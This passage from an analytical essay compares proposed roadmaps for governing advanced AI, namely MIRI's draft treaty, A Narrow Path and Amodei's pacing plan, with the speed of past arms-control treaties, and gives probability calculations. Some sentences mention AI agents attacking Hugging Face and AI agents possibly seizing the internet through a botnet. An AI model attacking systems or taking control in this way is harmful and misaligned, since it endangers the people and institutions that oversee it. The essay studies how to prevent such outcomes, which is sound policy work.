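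The November meeting added little that anyone could check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding on military decisions comes from the American treasury secretary and appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The idea also predates the attack, since President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

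On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a real change for a president who had opposed regulation, but gives no details of the guardrails and no start date for talks on them.

The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models also took effect that summer. It followed a timetable set in 2024, so it doesn't count as a response to the attack.

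It is too early to call the response slow. On 1 December, 133 days had passed since the July attack. To match the speed of the notification convention after Chernobyl, states would have to adopt a treaty by 21 December 2026. To match the hotline, they would have to sign an agreement by mid-March 2027. The incident channel could meet the March date, because it resembles the hotline in purpose and cost. Nothing announced so far resembles an inspection regime. The attack was a much smaller shock than Chernobyl or the missile crisis, and a worse incident might produce a stronger response.

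### When a pathway may use emergency rates

The months in the tables above are measured from the shock, but a pathway's schedule starts today. The schedule therefore also has to include the wait for the shock, which may be the longest part. If a suitable shock has a 10% chance of happening each year, the average wait is ten years.

An analyst can include this by giving the shock its own probability. Let s be the chance that it happens early enough, a the chance that the step then follows in time, and b the chance of completing the step in time without a shock. The overall chance is

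s × a + (1 − s) × b

For example, a hypothetical plan might need a treaty within five years. If the chance of a shock is 10% a year and the treaty takes a year to follow, the shock has to come in the first four years, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. If a is 30%, close to the two in seven above, and b is 5%, the overall chance is 0.34 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.05, or about 14%. A planner who used emergency rates without mentioning the shock would claim 30%.

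The value of *a* has to depend on the kind of step. The record gives some support for a high value if the step is a duty to notify, a communication line or a product that one company or government can develop alone. It gives none for inspections, because none of the seven shocks led to new international inspections within a year. Preparation also raises *a*. The 1985 guidelines made the 1986 convention possible, and planners can draft such texts without waiting for a disaster. The pathway should include this drafting as an ordinary step, with a date and an ordinary rate.

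Emergency rates of change also end when the emergency does. American aircraft production collapsed after 1945, and the pandemic talks lost their urgency while the annex was still being negotiated. A pathway that assumes 15 years of growth at wartime rates would need a government to keep up an extraordinary effort long after the event that justified it, and the analyst should explain why a government would do that.

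Stating that a pathway depends on a shock also shows readers what they are being asked to accept. Vinichenko and colleagues kept the fossil fuel declines of the Soviet collapse in a separate zone because nobody would choose such a crisis as a policy. Similarly, if a plan to prevent AI disasters works only after one has happened, any assessment of the plan has to include the damage from that disaster.

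## Applying the test to AI roadmaps

Roadmaps for keeping advanced AI safe depend on new agencies, inspections, open-ended research and agreements between rivals. No study seems to have compared the speeds these roadmaps require with historical rates. Writers on AI agreements use history mostly to find models to copy. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest model for limits on AI, and discusses its 15-year term and exit clause.

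*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty and matches its articles with precedents. It cautions that a precedent shows that governments can implement a mechanism, not that the mechanism will work. A precedent for a clause also doesn't show how long governments need to agree on it, so the test has to start from the dates.

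### Three roadmaps and their deadlines

Under a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The coalition would also ban research on better training methods, because these let developers reach the same abilities with less computing.

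*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies keep rivalry between states from undermining these measures. In the third, researchers work out how to build very capable AI that stays under human control.

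*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing AI progress without stopping it. Leading companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with China. Amodei says these steps need not happen strictly in this order.

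Few of the steps have dates, so their deadlines have to come from forecasts. MIRI's draft is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for that range from 2028 to 2033. Other forecasters expect human-level AI only around the middle of the century. Counted from the end of 2026, the plan has about 2 years if the date is 2028, 7 if it is 2033 and 24 if it is 2050. These deadlines are lenient, because a median date leaves an even chance that AI reaches that point sooner.

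Amodei's essay implies a much closer date. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Safeguards against that would have to be working by some point between March and September 2027.

| Roadmap | Step | Who acts | Deadline | What has to come first |
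|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Transparency and confidence-building measures | willing governments | can start now | nothing |
| MIRI's draft | Agreement in force | the United States and China, then nearly all other states | implied: before AI can automate AI research | leaders worried enough to stop |
| MIRI's draft | Technical body at work | the United States and China, as the first members of its council | implied: within 120 days of entry into force | agreement, budget, staff |
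| MIRI's draft | AI chips registered and gathered at declared sites | every member state | 120 days after entry into force | national laws, knowledge of where the chips are |
| MIRI's draft | Limits on training and research enforced | national authorities and inspectors | from entry into force | access to data centres and researchers |
| MIRI's draft | Alignment solved | researchers | none, potentially decades | a halt that holds |
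| *A Narrow Path* | Laws and institutions against uncontrolled AI | individual countries | immediately, to last 20 years | nothing |
| *A Narrow Path* | International oversight | governments | implied: within those 20 years | national measures |
| *A Narrow Path* | Science of controllable AI | researchers | none | stable oversight |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies | each leading company | immediately | nothing |
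| Amodei's plan | Shared standards and limits on pace | companies in democracies, with their governments | implied: March to September 2027 | legal permission for competitors to coordinate |
| Amodei's plan | Coordination with China | the United States and other democracies | none | ways to verify compliance |

### Placing MIRI's draft among the precedents

Jewell and Cherp's five-step method begins with the target case. Here, the target case is an agreement between the United States and China that is in force, with inspections in both countries, by the end of 2028, 2033 or 2050.

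The closest reference cases are treaties that rivals negotiated and that provide for inspections. The earlier sample contains four: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, INF, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the comprehensive test ban. START is a fifth. According to Scher and colleagues, it was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation and entered into force in 1994.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 4.5 years from the start of formal talks to entry into force, the INF Treaty 6.5, START 12 and the Chemical Weapons Convention 17. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force more than 30 years after talks began. None of the five would have met a two-year deadline, two would have met a seven-year deadline, and four would have met a 24-year deadline. These counts assume that talks open immediately, but the United States and China have not yet set a date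 for talks on limits of this kind.

The table classifies every part of the draft. "Many" means four or more cases that were fast enough, and "few" means one to three. These cutoffs are a convention suited to a tiny sample.

| Step | Time allowed | Closest past cases | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rivals, with inspections | 2 years | none of the five treaties | none |
| The same | 7 years | Non-Proliferation Treaty, INF | few |
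| The same | 24 years | these two, START, chemical convention | many |
| Technical body at work | 120 days after entry into force | chemical weapons inspectorate, after four years of preparation | few |
| Chips registered and gathered | 120 days after entry into force | inventories of warships and missiles | none for private property on this scale |
| Inspectors at data centres | from entry into force | mutual inspections under INF and START | few |
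| Limits on research | from entry into force | ban on biological weapons | none with reliable checks |
| Alignment solved | open | fusion and other open-ended research | no usable rate |

The chemical weapons inspectorate is a good precedent for the technical body, provided that governments pay for years of preparation in advance. If the United States and China hired no one until the agreement was in force, setting up an international inspectorate in 120 days would be unprecedented.

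Registering the chips looks harder. The draft covers every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule covers far more than the largest data centres. To move just a tenth of the nearly four million data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 in 120 days, members would have to move more than 3,000 a day.

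Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members exchanged inventories of large warships, and to START, whose members exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. Governments already owned those ships and weapons, but most AI chips belong to companies, so governments would first need the legal power to make the owners move them. The United States passed its law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry in 1998, the year after the convention took effect. On the same schedule, an AI agreement's 120-day deadline could pass before any chips were moved.

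For the research limits, the drafters count on interviews and whistleblowers. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI towards superintelligence. That number is less reassuring given that the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban. A defector described the programme to British intelligence only in 1989, 14 years after the ban took effect.

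The slowest step with a deadline is the agreement itself. Alignment research may well take longer, but it has no deadline because the draft lets the halt continue until that research succeeds.

### Adjusting for what is special about AI

The last step of the method is to ask what could make this case faster or slower than the precedents. MIRI's draft has some advantages over earlier plans. Only the United States and China would initially sit on its council, and each would have a veto, which removes one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan. But the council must also approve challenge inspections, which members can request when they suspect cheating. Its decisions generally need consensus, so either power could block an inspection that the other considers urgent.

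The draft also doesn't have to wait for tamper-proof chips to be invented, because inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the hardware. But that access makes the negotiation harder, since both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres.

Taiwan is a further complication, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

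Delay is more costly for AI than it was for weapons. According to an estimate that the drafters cite, the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. To offer the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate:

16 / 3^t

After one year the limit would be about five chips, and after two and a half years only one. The figure of 16 dates from November 2025, so on this trend even a single chip would need monitoring by about May 2028. The limits were set conservatively, which leaves some slack, and the technical body could lower them. But monitoring every chip is a different task from monitoring data centres, and none of the arms treaties dealt with a weapon that became three times easier to make each year.

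A severe incident might shorten the negotiations, although none of the seven shocks examined above led to new international inspections within a year. The early deadline is therefore well outside the historical record, even after allowing for the draft's advantages. If the 2033 forecast is right, the agreement would have to come about as fast as INF or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and talks would have to begin almost at once. If the relevant AI is still 24 years away, the time needed for diplomacy is no longer the main objection, but the technical assumptions of 2025 would almost certainly be obsolete by then.

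### The other two roadmaps

*A Narrow Path* begins with national laws, which need no foreign government's consent but can still take years. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force more than three years later, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models came two years after that. A ban on whole lines of AI development would probably meet more resistance. ControlAI called for immediate action in 2024, but the American bill on shutting down dangerous systems was still in committee in late November 2026.

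This plan needs many countries to act quickly, not just one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. National laws could provide a 20-year delay only if nearly every country able to build superintelligence passed and enforced them at about the same time. Countries rarely coordinate their timing this closely, and they did not do so with wind power.

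If the laws did hold, the international phase would have ample time. In the earlier estimate from twelve treaties and proposals, about 72% had a treaty in force after 17 years. The first phase of *A Narrow Path* is therefore the difficult one, although it looks easier because each government can act alone.

Amodei's plan starts with a step that a company can take without anyone's permission. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them by November. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But the evaluators' access may fall short of what Anthropic promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they do not appear to have full employee-like access, partly because AI companies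 have trade secrets to protect.

Limits on the pace of progress would take longer. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that competitors would need an antitrust exemption to agree on such limits. In his November essay, Amodei also outlines legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. No comparable AI law has gone from outline to enforcement by the following September.

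Amodei acknowledges the problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that "passing laws can take time" and that companies should set standards in parallel. Voluntary standards have faster precedents, such as the White House accord of September 2026, but these are promises and don't show how quickly a limit can take effect.

For cooperation with China, Amodei proposes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. His model for the speed limit is SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting missiles, which began in 1969 and produced a treaty in 1972. That would be an encouraging precedent, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. If a speed limit needs inspectors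 inside data centres, INF and START are the better comparison, and the required time rises from about three years to between six and twelve. The precedents for a full pause would be the same as for MIRI's draft.

Most of Amodei's early steps are faster than MIRI's because they bind fewer people and require less of them. Critics think they are also too weak. Amadori, who works at ControlAI, responded to Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by arguing in *alex amadori's shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. Historical speeds can't settle this dispute because the speed of a step doesn't show whether it is useful or necessary.

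### How the steps combine

A roadmap can fail even if each of its steps is likely to succeed. If a plan has four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is 0.7^4, or 24%. The steps may not be independent, however, and some can overlap.

Suppose a treaty has a 0.2 probability of taking 1 year, 0.5 of taking 3 years and 0.3 of taking 6 years. Building the inspection system has a 0.3 probability of taking 1 year, 0.4 of taking 2 years and 0.3 of taking 5 years. These numbers are invented. The plan requires both to be finished within four years.

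If work on inspections starts only after the treaty is in force, three combinations meet the deadline:

- treaty in 1 year, inspections in 1: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- treaty in 1 year, inspections in 2: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- treaty in 3 years, inspections in 1: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The total is 29%. If both start today, each has a 70% chance of finishing within four years, and the chance that both finish in that time is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

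That calculation still assumes that progress on the treaty is independent of progress on inspections. If the same political will drives both, a fast treaty comes with fast inspections, and the chance in parallel rises to 70%. Faster progress on one can also come at the expense of the other, as when the negotiators of the 1963 test ban saved time by leaving out inspections. The table shows the extreme cases.

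| Link between the two steps | One after the other | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The faster the treaty, the slower the inspections | 0% | 40% |
| Independent | 29% | 49% |
| Both speed up together | 30% | 70% |

Starting early helps in every row. At least with these numbers, a shared cause makes a large difference only when the steps overlap, because a three-year treaty leaves just one year for inspections that start afterwards. This is a reason to hire and train inspectors before the agreement MIRI drafted takes effect.

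An uncertain deadline needs one more calculation. The analyst works out the chance of finishing by each possible date, multiplies it by the probability that this date is the true deadline, and adds up the results:

chance of success = sum of P(deadline is d) × P(steps are finished by d)

Take the three forecasts and give them invented probabilities of 0.3 for 2 years, 0.4 for 7 and 0.3 for 24. When the steps run one after the other and are independent, their chance of being finished is 6% after 2 years, 64% after 7 and 100% after 24. The overall chance is

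0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.57

In parallel, the three chances are 14%, 100% and 100%, which gives 74% overall.

The correct chance of finishing in sequence is 57%. Using the average deadline of 10.6 years gives 91%, because the late forecast adds many years in which the steps are already complete. Those years can't make up for the years missing in the early case. For the same reason, people who disagree about AI forecasts should each state a range and calculate the result for all of it, rather than average their dates.

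The formula also treats the deadline as unrelated to the speed of the steps. Fast AI progress could bring serious incidents sooner and push governments to act, or it could increase the rewards of winning and make governments less willing to stop. If either effect is strong, the chance of finishing has to differ between the early and late cases for that reason too.

### What the proposers answer

All three roadmaps allow partial measures to start before the full plan. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that begins with transparency and confidence-building, and they want a complete text ready when leaders decide to act. Starting early lets steps run in parallel instead of in sequence, and it can delay the deadline. If a temporary pause extended the deadline in the example above from four years to six, the chance of finishing in sequence would rise from 29% to 55%.

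An analyst should count only the time a partial measure gains. By the estimates above, an American pause would gain about six months and a joint American and Chinese pause a couple of years. A partial agreement can also remove the pressure for a full one. The 1963 test ban may have done this, because it stopped the explosions that spread radioactive fallout but left underground tests for later.

Another answer is that *a halt gives slower steps more time*, above all alignment research. Similarly, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario AI 2027, want superintelligence to arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

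Davidson's formula shows how much such delays could affect the chance of success. The table assumes ten years of failure so far and five years left if there is no delay. It uses his optimistic and conservative values for p, the chance of success in the first year.

| Time for research | Chance if p is 1/50 | Chance if p is 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, no delay | 8% | 2% |
| 7 years, as Amodei hopes | 11% | 2% |
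| 10 years, as Kokotajlo and Larsen suggest | 14% | 3% |
| 20 years, as in *A Narrow Path* | 25% | 6% |
| 40 years, a long halt under MIRI's draft | 40% | 11% |

A long halt raises the chance of solving the problem far more than a short one, so this answer greatly changes the calculation for research, but it doesn't make the halt easier to obtain. In the optimistic column, the chance of solving the problem is 25% with a 20-year halt and 8% with the five years research would otherwise have. If the halt has a 57% chance of starting in time, the combined chance is 0.57 × 25% + 0.43 × 8%, or about 18%. Quoting only the 25% would leave out the fact that it depends on a treaty.

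The table treats all years as equally productive, which Amodei would dispute. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and he compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models. MIRI's draft would keep existing models in use, so researchers could continue to study them, and the technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. But researchers would have no new, more capable models to study, so a year of research during a halt might yield less.

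AI could also speed up the research. As calculated earlier, a tenfold acceleration would raise the five-year chance of a breakthrough from 8% to 46%, which is higher than the chance during a 40-year halt at the ordinary pace. Scher and colleagues reply that AI systems able to do this work may themselves be unsafe, while weaker ones may not solve the problem quickly. Their stronger point is that if research fails during a halt, people can extend the halt and keep trying, but if it fails while AI is advancing at full speed, somebody may build superintelligence anyway. Two plans with the same chance of a breakthrough can therefore carry very different risks.

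The last answer is that *a low chance of success does not make a plan wrong to attempt*. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, but argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction would justify the agreement. Suppose their plan had a 10% chance of succeeding, and success would cut that risk from 10% to 2%. Attempting it would lower the expected risk by 0.8 percentage points, an enormous benefit if the attempt has few downsides.

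This is a sound argument about what to do, but it leaves the 10% chance of success unchanged. It also supports every plan that might prevent extinction, including plans that compete for the same officials, money and public attention. To choose between them, people still need to know how likely each is to work in time and how much it would reduce the risk. An attempt may also have side effects. Failed talks could deepen distrust, while unsuccessful campaigning could produce drafts and trained inspectors that are useful later.

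Whether missing political will counts as an obstacle depends on the reader. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. A campaigner has to treat these attitudes as constraints and estimate how likely they are to change. The American and Chinese presidents could decide to change them, so an analyst advising one president should treat that president's consent as a choice and only the other's as uncertain.
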